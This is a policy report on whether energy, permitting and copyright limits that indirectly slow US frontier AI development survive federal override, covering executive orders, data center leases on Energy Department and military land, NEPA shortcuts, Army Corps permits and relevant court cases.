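# Whether energy, permitting and copyright limits on AI survive national-security override and federal fast-tracking

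## How energy, permits and copyright slow AI, and who can remove them

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, depend on data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips that train the models and later run them for users. A data center needs land, cooling water, a grid connection and a lot of electricity. Training also takes enormous quantities of text, images and code, much of it copyrighted. American law had rules for all of this long before AI became a concern. City councils zone land, state agencies issue air and water permits, utilities decide when a large customer can connect, and authors can sue people who copy their books.

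An indirect brake is a rule, shortage or legal risk that slows AI development without being meant to. Examples include a county's refusal to rezone farmland for a data center because neighbors fear the noise, and a novelist's lawsuit over training data. A legal cap on the computing power used in a training run would be a direct brake, because it targets AI itself.

Some people who think AI is moving too fast have come to count on energy, permitting and copyright limits to slow it indirectly. Whether they can rely on these limits depends on what happens when a government decides that AI is vital to the nation and sets out to remove obstacles to it. The United States is the main test because American companies have built most of the largest models and the Trump administration openly declared that intention in 2025.

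### Why some people count on them

One attraction is that the laws already exist, so a copyright suit can go ahead with a plaintiff and money, without Congress passing and the president signing a new statute on frontier AI. An early forum post, *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed*, suggested that donors worried about AI could pay for artists' suits against OpenAI, as the billionaire Peter Thiel paid for other people's lawsuit against the news site Gawker. The artists would not have to share the donors' worries. If the courts then required a license for every work in a training set, developers would have less data and weaker models. Many plaintiffs have since sued unprompted, and Lawfare, a site on law and national security, cited a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. Lawfare added that training on huge bodies of text might stop being feasible if judges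 decide that it is not fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

Electricity slows AI mainly through delay, because its price hardly matters to developers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants faster construction, put the capital cost of a data center built around Nvidia's H100 chip at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, and the cost of power at about 5 percent of that annual figure. Doubling the electricity price would therefore add about $560 a year per chip, and few developers would stop building over it. They lose much more when a chip sits unused for lack of a grid connection. IFP put the average time to build a transmission line at ten years, and noted that US construction of new lines had fallen from 4,000 miles in 2013 to about 500 miles a year.

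Developers will pay a lot to avoid waiting for grid power. According to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced a long wait in Memphis and rented portable gas generators instead, which cost far more per unit of power. Where developers can buy an alternative like this, grid delays do little to slow AI, even without government intervention.

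Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. Data Center Watch, which tracks these fights, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that protesters blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026 (Ars Technica, *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests*, 2026). The count combines cancellations with delays, and a developer who loses one site may already be negotiating for another, so it gives little idea of how much computing power never got built.

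In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt new AI data centers nationwide until strong safeguards on safety, jobs, electricity prices and the environment are in place. The stated aim was to slow AI and "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge called this indirect approach a "double-bank shot", because Congress would regulate buildings to limit computing power, and limit computing power to pause capabilities.

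### The objection: a determined government will clear them away

An override is government action that stops an energy, permitting or copyright limit from constraining AI. The argument against relying on these indirect limits is that they last only until someone powerful objects, and that AI is now important enough for powerful people to object.

Some of those who make this objection want AI to slow down. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a LessWrong post by a writer who takes extinction risk from AI seriously, predicted that even if Congress passed a moratorium, military competition with China, economic bets on AI growth and well-funded lobbying would together get it repealed unless public support became much broader. The writer also thought a year-long freeze might delay frontier capabilities by only months, because existing data centers would keep running and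 the labs would put their capital into research and power supply.

Advocates of building AI quickly have recommended overriding such limits since at least 2024. That year, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that power would be a binding constraint on future training clusters and that American natural gas could supply it. He called for removing permitting rules and climate commitments, which he considered self-imposed obstacles, for the sake of national security. IFP took a similar view in 2025 and proposed "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, around 50 times larger than the biggest at the time, including on federal land "where local control is limited". The president would speed up permits using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute for steering industry toward defense needs.

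Under IFP's plan, companies would get faster energy and permits only if they committed to protecting their models from theft by foreign governments. The government would lose a way to slow AI but get a safeguard in return. That is a better deal than getting nothing, though still a bad one for anyone whose only aim was delay.

Copyright has attracted the same kind of proposal. *The U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, warned that damages claims in the trillions could lead the United States to lose its race with China. It asked Trump to use the Defense Production Act to make copyright holders license their works on reasonable terms. In *How Trump can fight data center bans* (Washington Examiner, November 2026), Overcash argued that the president already had the legal tools to override state moratoria and only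 needed to use them.

All of this gives a government a motive, but it also needs legal authority, and calling something a matter of national security does not supply it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power. The political forecast is also less certain than it looks. The LessWrong prediction concerned a single federal moratorium, which Congress could repeal in one vote, but there are many local bans, each with its own council and voters. Fortune (2026) reported a June 2026 poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centers near their homes. Christian Britschgi, in Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), doubted that state legislatures would protect anything so unpopular from local bans, although they had done so for housing.

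An indirect limit on AI can also fail without a government overriding it. Purser pointed out that when Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, construction continued in the surrounding region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business have since committed billions across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The industry's continued growth therefore does not show that a government has removed a limit, because developers may have paid to get around it or moved elsewhere.

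### How the United States declared AI a strategic priority

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden signed an order that opened federal land to AI data centers on the condition that they ran on clean energy. Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office and later revoked Biden's order.

The fullest statement, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), followed on July 23. Its epigraph, from Trump, calls it "a national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction describes a race for global dominance in AI and compares it to the space race. Three officials signed it, including Marco Rubio as national security adviser.

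The plan's second part, on infrastructure, connects the race to the frictions. American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, the White House wrote, "while China has rapidly built out their grid", and the permitting system makes it "almost impossible" to build at the speed AI requires. The remedies include:

- new categorical exclusions, which are classes of action that a federal agency has found to need no detailed environmental study
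- fewer or simpler rules under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act
- federal land for data centers and the power plants that serve them
- measures to keep existing power plants from closing early

The plan was a list of recommendations and bound nobody. Trump signed an order the same day (Executive Order 14318) that turned several of the permitting items into instructions to agencies, but a president cannot amend a statute by executive order. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers* notes that neither the plan nor the order gave express direction to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. The Volokh Conspiracy writer complained that the plan offered no solution on copyright.

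In its plan, the White House proposes steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome AI regulations" but disclaims any wish to interfere with "prudent laws". Hours after the plan's release, Trump called for a federal AI standard that "supersedes all states", according to Construction Dive. Both statements were about state regulation of AI, not local land-use decisions such as a county's refusal to rezone a field.

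### The tools of override

Officials who want a friction gone have six main tools.

- Exemption: the rule stops applying. Trump's July 2025 order, for example, presumes that federal funding of less than half a project's cost does not trigger NEPA, the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions.
- Faster procedure, or fast-tracking: the requirement stays, but officials shorten or narrow the process for meeting it. Under a federal program called FAST-41, agencies commit to a permitting timetable.
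- Federal land: the project moves to ground where state and local governments have less say. Anthropic proposed in July 2025 that the government lease out Defense and Energy Department land, "avoiding the need for state and local zoning".
- Preemption: valid federal law displaces state or local law. Congress could, for instance, forbid counties to ban data centers.
- Emergency order: an official invokes a power that Congress wrote for crises. The Energy Secretary might order a coal plant to keep running past its closing date.
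- Intervention in court: government lawyers take a side in somebody else's lawsuit. They might tell a judge in a citizen suit, where private parties enforce an environmental statute, that shutting down a data center's turbines would harm national security.

These tools differ in strength. Fast-tracking is the mildest, because the agency can still refuse. ESA, an environmental consultancy, welcomed the wider use of FAST-41 but warned its clients that dates on a dashboard do not guarantee approval. Tim Fist of IFP told ChinaTalk that a developer on Defense or Energy Department land bypasses many state and local permits, but that NEPA then applies automatically. He proposed also using the Defense Production Act. The Act's familiar uses are prioritizing defense orders and financing production, so using it against permits would be a departure.

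### An example: a 500-megawatt campus on private land

Suppose a company wants to build a 500-megawatt AI campus on private farmland, with gas turbines on site and a wetland in one corner. IFP equated 30 megawatts, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, with the consumption of 25,000 American households. By that measure, the campus would use about as much power as 400,000 households. Its capacity is five times the threshold for faster federal permitting of data centers under the July 2025 order.

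Who can block an AI project depends on how American law divides authority. The Constitution gives Congress specific powers, including those over interstate commerce and copyright. States keep general power over land and public health, and they mostly delegate zoning to cities and counties. Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national minimum standards for pollution, and state agencies issue most of the permits. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the interstate electricity system, while state commissions regulate retail service and, in most cases, new power plants. In many regions, a separate grid operator runs the transmission system and the power market.

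| Requirement | Who decides | President or federal agency | Congress | State | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county, under state law | Neither, on private land | Could preempt it by statute | Can overrule the county by statute | Can void an unlawful refusal |
| Air permit | Usually a state or local air agency | President alone cannot waive it; EPA can loosen federal standards but not stricter state ones | Can amend the Clean Air Act | Can ease its rules down to the federal minimum | Can void a permit, or enforce the law against a plant without one |
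| Water permit | Army Corps of Engineers for the wetland; usually a state agency for discharges | President alone cannot waive it; the Corps can issue a general permit for wetlands | Can amend the Clean Water Act | Controls most discharge permits, and water rights | Can void a permit |
| Grid connection | The utility and any regional grid operator, under FERC and state rules | President alone cannot grant it; FERC can rewrite rules for the interstate system | Can widen FERC's powers | Can change the terms of retail service | Can set aside FERC or state rules |
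| Power supply | Utilities and private generators; state regulators for most new plants | Energy Secretary can order existing plants to run in an emergency | Can fund new supply or ease its approval | Can approve new plants faster | Can strike down an emergency order |
| Training data | Federal courts, under copyright law | Neither can amend the Copyright Act | Can create an exemption | No, copyright is federal | Can rule that the copying is fair use |

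Congress appears in every row of the table, which gives it the most formal power to remove these limits. It is also the slowest actor, and its members answer to the same voters who attend zoning hearings. A president acting through agencies can do the most where a federal official already makes the decision, as with the wetland permit, and the least on zoning and copyright. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers similarly told developers in 2025 that even if federal agencies do everything Trump asked of them, a project still has to meet state air and water requirements and get local siting approval.

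Power supply depends only partly on law. GE Vernova, the world's largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030 by the time IFP wrote, and an emergency order cannot supply turbines that have not been built. The Energy Secretary can keep old coal plants open, which helps a little. IFP counted 35 gigawatts of coal capacity due to retire by the end of 2029 and judged that this would not be enough for the whole build-out.

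The company needs approval in nearly every row, so a single county can keep the campus off that farmland by refusing, even after the federal government has cleared everything else. The company can still try the next county.

### What to ask of each case

Limits on AI can fail in several ways, and governments announce far more than they carry out, so four questions apply to any claimed override. The first is which limit officials tried to remove, because a shorter federal review doesn't help a project that is waiting for an electrical transformer. The second is what legal authority they used, and whether Congress had granted it for anything like this purpose. The third is who could resist, and whether they did. Governors, utility commissions, judges, neighbors and copyright holders all have some power to refuse, though they lose money or political standing when they use it. The fourth is what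 had changed in practice by December 2026: whether a company had signed a lease, connected to the grid, started its turbines or got a lawsuit dismissed that it would otherwise have lost.

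## Data centers on federal land

The federal government owns more than a quarter of the land in the United States, and county zoning usually does not apply there. A company that cannot get a field rezoned might therefore lease part of a nuclear laboratory or an air base instead. Presidents Biden and Trump both offered developers that option, on different terms.

### Biden's conditions and their removal

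Biden's Executive Order 14141, signed on January 14, 2025, required the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites where private companies could build frontier AI data centers. The companies would lease the land and pay for everything they put on it. They also had to bring enough new clean power to cover the data center's full demand, meet labor standards during construction, and assess the national-security implications of models they developed there. Nuclear plants and gas plants that capture their carbon counted as clean power, but ordinary gas plants did not.

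Trump left Biden's order in place for six months while his Energy Department looked for sites. In April 2025 the department published a list of 16. On July 23 Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14318, on permitting, but told agencies to keep leasing federal land. The next day the department chose four of the 16 sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah in Kentucky, and Savannah River in South Carolina. It said it might pick private partners by the end of the year.

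The revocation removed the clean-power and labor conditions but created no new authority to lease land. The Atomic Energy Act and the Department of Energy Organization Act already allowed leases of the department's land, and section 2667 of Title 10 already allowed leases on military bases. A later president could put the conditions back into new leases without asking Congress.

### What happened at the Energy Department's sites

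Both administrations wanted data centers running on federal land by the end of 2027. The department's main sites were well short of that goal in the second half of 2026. The table also includes Portsmouth, Ohio, which was on the list of 16 but not one of the four.

| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Land lease | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Apparently none chosen | Open | None apparent | None apparent |
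| Oak Ridge | None; department turned proposals down for now | None | None | None |
| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra building the power supply | 1.8 gigawatts | Unsigned in late August | Completion planned for 2031 |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | In negotiation in July | Awaiting a lease |
| Portsmouth | SB Energy | 10 gigawatts announced | Unsigned in late August | Ceremony in March; first 800 megawatts due in 2028 |

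The department offered land in Idaho first, in September 2025. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) put the area at about 44,000 acres, while *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, put it at up to 100,000. The department offered little besides land. Tenants could not use the laboratory's power lines or water rights and had to arrange their own fiber. A developer would need to find a utility or build a power plant, and buy Idaho water rights on the open market. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) warned that applicants would get no department money under the program and would mostly pay rent in cash. The department planned to select several projects by mid-December 2025, but it appears to have announced none.

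At Oak Ridge the department offered two much smaller parcels, of 95 and 150 acres. The larger included 83 acres of a national historical park on the site of a wartime enrichment plant. In August 2026 a department spokesman said the department was turning down companies' proposals for now, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The spokesman explained only that the department would concentrate on completing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, and did not mention the two-year moratoria on data centers that both counties around Oak Ridge had adopted. Neither moratorium covered the city.

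The Savannah River project got further. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's weapons arm, offered 3,103 acres there in ten tracts, and in July 2026 it chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) describes a data center with 2 gigawatts of its own generation, first from gas and later from advanced nuclear reactors.

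The department announced its Paducah partners the same month. NextEra, a large power company, plans 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries at or near the campus, in a private investment of more than $100 billion. The electricity supply agreement still needed approval from the Kentucky Public Service Commission, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). A state regulator can therefore delay a project on federal land that the Energy Secretary has endorsed.

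Old nuclear sites can require long cleanups. The Department of Energy expects to be cleaning up Paducah, including a large plume of contaminated groundwater, until 2065 at a cost of about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Developers accept this partly because enrichment plants used so much electricity that transmission lines already run to the sites. Elsewhere, a developer might wait years for a line.

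### Portsmouth and the private land around it

The project at Portsmouth, another former enrichment plant, is by far the largest of these. In March 2026 the department announced that SB Energy, owned by the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, would build a 10-gigawatt data center and 10 gigawatts of power plants there. Gas would supply 9.2 gigawatts of the generating capacity, and Japan would provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants under its trade agreement with the United States, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Two cabinet secretaries attended a groundbreaking the same day.

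In April, the Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) described the data center as standing "on leased land." Four months later, Pounds reported that officials were still working to complete and sign the lease.

By then SB Energy was applying to build on private land near the plant. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reported that the company had asked Ohio's environmental agency for permission to fill streams and wetlands on a little over 1,000 acres, which it already held options to buy. In October, *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reported on SB Energy's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which described 17 data center buildings with about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. The company expected most of the buildings to stand outside the department's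 property.

OpenAI has agreed to rent that capacity from SB Energy, for 20 years according to Forster and 10 according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). This contract is separate from the land lease with the government. OpenAI said that the first 800 megawatts would draw mainly on the existing grid.

The project that officials have promoted as the leading example of AI on federal land will mostly use private land. The federal site probably brought it some benefits, such as Japanese finance and cabinet-level attention. But zoning was probably not the main obstacle in Pike County, because a developer that needed to escape local zoning would be unlikely to put most of its buildings where local government keeps its normal powers.

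The county could still bargain over property tax. On November 18 its commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet that their lawyers had finished at 1:30 that morning (Salley, 2026). The county would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years, and in return the company would pay local schools and governments $1.5 billion if it built all 17 buildings, and less if it built fewer (Pike County, 2026). Neither side had signed a binding agreement, and the county's lawyer told the meeting that no money would be paid until both did.

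### Military bases and the Navy's site in San Diego

The armed services can lease out land they own but do not currently need, normally for at least its market value. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Pentagon to use this authority for data centers. That October, the Air Force invited lease proposals for parts of five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Edwards in California, Robins in Georgia and McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. The Army began a similar search at bases including Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. These invitations do not commit anyone to build. The service still has to choose a developer, study the environmental effects and agree on a lease, and the developer has to find power.

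Most of these bases are large and some are remote, but the Navy's NAVWAR site, named after the information warfare command that works there, covers 70 acres in the middle of San Diego. The Navy wants to redevelop it, and earlier plans were for housing. In October 2026, the developers the Navy had selected acknowledged that they were considering a data center (Bowen, 2026, *San Diego lawmakers oppose data center concept at NAVWAR campus*). Public records showed that a firm belonging to the developer Doug Manchester had been talking to local energy utilities about a 400-megawatt data center there (Elmer, 2026, *Manchester Group Pitches Massive Data Center at NAVWAR Site*). It would use as much power as 300,000 homes, based on the utilities' rule of thumb that a gigawatt supplies about 750,000.

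San Diego was preparing to ban data centers, but the city would have almost no power to stop one on Navy land, according to *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site* (Elmer, 2026). Other local governments in the county had adopted bans or moratoria by late November (Goldwasser, 2026, *San Diego cities push back on data centers*), but these don't bind the Navy either.

Congress could stop the project, because the Constitution gives it full power over federal property. Representative Sara Jacobs proposed a bill that would require local approval for any data center on the site (Elmer, 2026, *Congress Could Give San Diego More Say Over Proposed Data Center*). By the end of October, four members of the city's congressional delegation had promised legislation against the project (Horton, 2026, *San Diego congressional Democrats vow legislation to block NAVWAR data center*).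 Such a bill would have to pass both houses, and a president who wants data centers on federal land could veto it. The delegation can also press the Navy directly, and the Navy can choose housing for the site instead.

### What federal land removes and what it leaves

Suppose that the company with the 500-megawatt campus gives up on its farmland and leases part of a federal site.

A data center on federal land usually doesn't need a county zoning hearing, because a county cannot decide what the United States does with its own property. This protection is strongest for the government's own buildings. It is weaker for a private company that runs a commercial data center on leased federal land, where a court might ask whether the county's rule interferes with a federal purpose. The company's case would be stronger if a federal department had signed the lease specifically to get an AI data center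 built.

State environmental permits are harder to avoid. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock*. Granite Rock mined limestone in a national forest at Big Sur. After the US Forest Service approved the company's plans, California's coastal agency told it to apply for a state permit as well. The company argued that federal law barred states from requiring any permit on federal land.

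It lost 5–4. The majority distinguished between land-use planning, which determines how land is used, and environmental regulation, which limits environmental damage whatever the use. The justices assumed, without deciding, that federal law barred the state from planning the use of national forest land. They held that California could still require a permit, because the state might use the permit only to set environmental conditions.

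A state can therefore limit pollution from a tenant's gas turbines, but it cannot decide that an air base is the wrong place for a data center. A harder case is a noise or emissions limit so strict that no data center could meet it, which would amount to a ban. A federal appeals court struck down a similar restriction in 1998, a South Dakota county's ban on new surface metal mining in an area that was mostly national forest. Federal mining law encouraged such mining. No statute encourages data centers on federal land in the same way, so a state might have somewhat more room to restrict them than the county did.

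*Granite Rock* does not settle the question at some bases, where the state long ago gave the federal government exclusive jurisdiction. In these federal enclaves, state laws passed after the transfer generally do not apply unless Congress has allowed them to. One part of a base can be an enclave while another is not. Congress has mostly allowed state law to apply to air and water pollution. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act require even federal facilities to follow state pollution rules, with narrow exemptions that the president can grant. A private tenant that runs its own turbines needs an air permit like any other operator.

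Building on federal land avoids the county but triggers NEPA, as Fist of IFP pointed out, because signing a lease is a federal decision. A project on private farmland may not need a federal decision. For the Idaho site, the department told developers it would liberally use categorical exclusions, which spare a project the detailed study, according to Hogan Lovells. Opponents can challenge the use of an exclusion in court.

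In 2006 the Navy leased Manchester's company another downtown San Diego property, the Broadway Complex, and a local coalition sued over the environmental review. The coalition had no power to refuse the project, but its lawsuit was still running in 2016, when the Navy won in the federal appeals court.

The largest remaining need is electricity, which a lease of federal land does not provide. The tenant can connect to a utility, which may mean waiting for new lines and for state regulators. Or it can build its own power plant, which requires air permits, a gas pipeline and scarce turbines.

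### How much of the buildout could go on federal land

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast in December 2024 that American data centers would need between 74 and 132 gigawatts in 2028, up from roughly 40 in 2023 on the same assumptions, an increase of about 34 to 92 gigawatts in five years. The forecast covers demand rather than construction and predates the largest AI projects, but it gives a sense of scale.

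Paducah and Savannah River together come to 2.8 gigawatts, and NAVWAR would bring the total to 3.2. Counting all of Portsmouth's 8 gigawatts would raise it to about 11, but most of the buildings there will stand on private land. If just under half of Portsmouth's capacity ended up on the department's property, the total would be around 7 gigawatts. Idaho and the Army and Air Force bases could add to that.

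Seven gigawatts is about a fifth of the growth to 2028 in the laboratory's low forecast and a thirteenth in its high one, but only 800 megawatts of it is scheduled before 2029. That capacity, the first at Portsmouth, is 1 to 2 percent of the forecast growth and may not be on federal land. Paducah's developers do not plan to finish until 2031.

The government has plenty of land, and the Idaho site alone could hold many campuses. But it cannot supply power to that land quickly. Until it can, federal sites will help most where a developer has access to electricity but faces a hostile local government. NAVWAR may fit that description if the San Diego utilities can supply 400 megawatts.

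## Shortened environmental review for data centers

Leasing federal land for a data center usually triggers an environmental review under NEPA. A data center on private land may also need a review if it fills a protected wetland or takes federal money. Trump ordered agencies to shorten these reviews in July 2025, two months after the Supreme Court told judges to defer to the agencies that write them. In December 2026, Congress took away judges' power to halt a project over an inadequate review.

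### How a NEPA review works

NEPA dates from 1970 and governs only procedure, so an agency may find that a project would do harm and approve it anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains that finishing a review neither grants nor denies approval, because other statutes govern the permit. NEPA slows projects because reviews take time and can lead to lawsuits.

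| Level of review | When an agency uses it | Deadline since 2023 | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a class that normally has no significant effect | None | Days to months |
| Environmental assessment | The effects might be significant | One year | Months to more than a year |
| Environmental impact statement | The effects are likely to be significant | Two years | Median of 2.2 years in 2024 |

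The agency first checks whether an exclusion fits. If none does, or if something unusual about the site, such as a rare species, rules one out, the agency writes an assessment. The assessment leads to either a finding of no significant impact or a full impact statement, which can run to thousands of pages. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that about 95 percent of reviews were exclusions and less than 1 percent were full statements.

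Congress set the one- and two-year deadlines in the 2023 law that raised the debt ceiling. An agency can extend them after consulting the applicant, and an applicant can ask a court to enforce them. The median full environmental impact statement took about three and a half years between 2010 and 2018, and much of the improvement since then came before Trump returned to office.

### Which projects the July 2025 order covers

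Executive Order 14318, printed in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), promises faster treatment to "Qualifying Projects". It defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference (running a trained model), simulation or synthetic data. Such a project qualifies if it meets any one of four tests:

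- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load
- it protects national security
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it

The second test repeats the definition, so any AI data center above 100 megawatts qualifies automatically, without an official having to find that it helps national security. The other tests matter more for the supporting projects the order also covers, including transmission lines, gas pipelines, turbines and chip factories.

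The 500-megawatt campus on private farmland would qualify easily, but qualifying would not give it a permit. Agencies must carry out the order within existing law, and a developer cannot sue an agency for ignoring it.

### Exclusions, timetables and federal money

Trump gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help qualifying projects. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, was to work with the agencies on new exclusions. Each agency could rely on "any sufficient basis" it chose for these.

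An exclusion can cut permitting from several years to a few weeks in the most extreme cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026). The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) reports that agencies had adopted 195 exclusions from the start of the administration to June 2026. These cover all kinds of federal action, and it is unclear how many of them a data center could use.

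Congress has also allowed agencies to borrow each other's exclusions since 2023. The Department of Energy's *DOE Adoption of U.S. Coast Guard CX L14 (July 13, 2026)* (2026) concerns an exclusion for new construction on land that meets several conditions. The department described the exclusion as relevant to its own operations. An opponent could argue that a gigawatt data center with its own power plant differs in kind from the projects the Coast Guard had in mind. The department has also created an exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors, subject to conditions on each project, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes. This might eventually help developers who plan to add reactors, as Amentum does at Savannah River.

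In January 2026 the Council on Environmental Quality completed the repeal of its government-wide NEPA regulations and left agencies to write their own procedures with its guidance. In that guidance, the Council (2026) told agencies to support each new categorical exclusion with a record of reliable data, which is stricter than "any sufficient basis", and said that NEPA does not require public comment on a new exclusion. Greenberg Traurig's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* adds that the Council discouraged agencies from seeking comment when they borrow another agency's exclusion. An agency may keep using a borrowed exclusion after the original agency drops it, as long as the reasoning still holds.

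Since 2023, NEPA has exempted federal loans, grants and other aid when the agency lacks sufficient control over how the recipient uses them. Trump's order told agencies to presume that they lack such control when federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost. A $4.9 billion federal loan to a $10 billion data center would therefore presumably not trigger a review. The order also told the Commerce Department to set up financial support for qualifying projects, so developers could receive aid without triggering NEPA review. But the statute sets no 50 percent threshold, and a judge could find that an agency with a 30 percent stake and a veto over the design had sufficient control.

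For projects that still need a review, the order relies on the FAST-41 permitting program. The program's director may post a project and its permitting schedule on a public dashboard within 30 days after an agency reports it. The director can then try to move the project into the full program, where agencies coordinate their work and opponents have two years to sue instead of six. None of this helps a project that needs no federal approval.

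### Wetlands and endangered species

Anyone who fills a federally protected wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under the Clean Water Act. The Corps issues individual permits case by case and nationwide permits that approve a whole class of activity in advance (Mitchell Williams, *Nationwide Permits/Clean Water Act*, 2026). The Corps does the NEPA review for a nationwide permit once, when it issues the permit, so projects that use the permit don't need their own reviews.

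Trump gave the Army 180 days to decide whether data centers needed a nationwide permit. The Army Corps of Engineers met that deadline, finalizing 57 nationwide permits on January 8, 2026, and explicitly making data centers eligible, according to Troutman's *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (2026). The only wholly new permit was for fish passages; the Corps added data centers to its existing permit for commercial developments, which covers the loss of up to half an acre of wetland or stream.

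The environmental group NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* called this a new shortcut for data centers. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026) describes the changes to the whole package as modest. The half-acre limit supports Sidley's view. A developer filling a small wet corner of a site can use the permit, but one filling ten acres still needs an individual permit and the review that comes with it. The nationwide permits took effect on March 15, 2026, and last five years.

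Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must consult wildlife officials before it approves anything that might harm a listed species. Trump told agencies to hold a single consultation covering common construction activities over the next ten years, so that wildlife officials would not have to start from scratch with each data center. Agencies were to begin the consultation when the Interior and Energy Departments identified sites on federal land.

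The Act also lets a committee of senior officials, nicknamed the God Squad, exempt a federal action even if it threatens a species' survival. The committee must grant the exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. In that case, one cabinet member in effect makes the decision, and the Act does not define national security. A lease for an AI data center on an air base would be an obvious candidate for this exemption.

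The Endangered Species Committee had granted only two exemptions before 2025, neither on national-security grounds. Developers have rarely needed one. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined 88,290 consultations that the US Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between 2008 and 2015, and found none in which the agency stopped a project because it endangered a species. Consultation delays developers and sometimes changes their plans, but it seldom stops a data center, so an exemption would usually save them months at most.

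### Building before the air permit arrives

A large gas plant needs a Clean Air Act permit before construction starts. For years, the EPA read "construction" broadly, so a developer waiting for a turbine permit often could not start building the data center next to the turbines.

In September 2025 the EPA issued guidance that narrowed what counts as starting construction. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* explains that developers may now put up foundations, structural steel and outside walls while they wait for a permit. They still cannot install turbines, lay the foundations for them or connect their piping. The law firm thought the change might save months on a project with a slow permit.

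Guidance is easy for the next administration to withdraw, so the EPA set out to write the change into its regulations. It expected to propose a rule by January 2026 and finish it by September, but it didn't publish the proposal until May. The EPA (2026) listed cement pads, wiring, piping and support structures among the items developers could build early, as long as those items emit nothing. The requirements for the polluting equipment would stay the same (Sidley, *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects*, 2026).

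The change could still make it politically harder for a state to refuse a permit, although the company takes a risk by building early. A state official considering a permit for the farmland campus today may be deciding about an empty field. Under the new approach, a billion-dollar building may already be finished, with the company and the county treasurer both waiting for the turbines to start.

### Why Seven County may matter more than the order

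In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court considered an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator had approved the railway after writing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval, partly because the regulator had not fully studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil at its destination.

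The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. The majority held that the regulator did not have to study drilling and refining, which were separate projects. It also told judges to give agencies substantial deference on which effects to study and in how much detail. It added that a gap in a review does not by itself justify canceling a project's approval.

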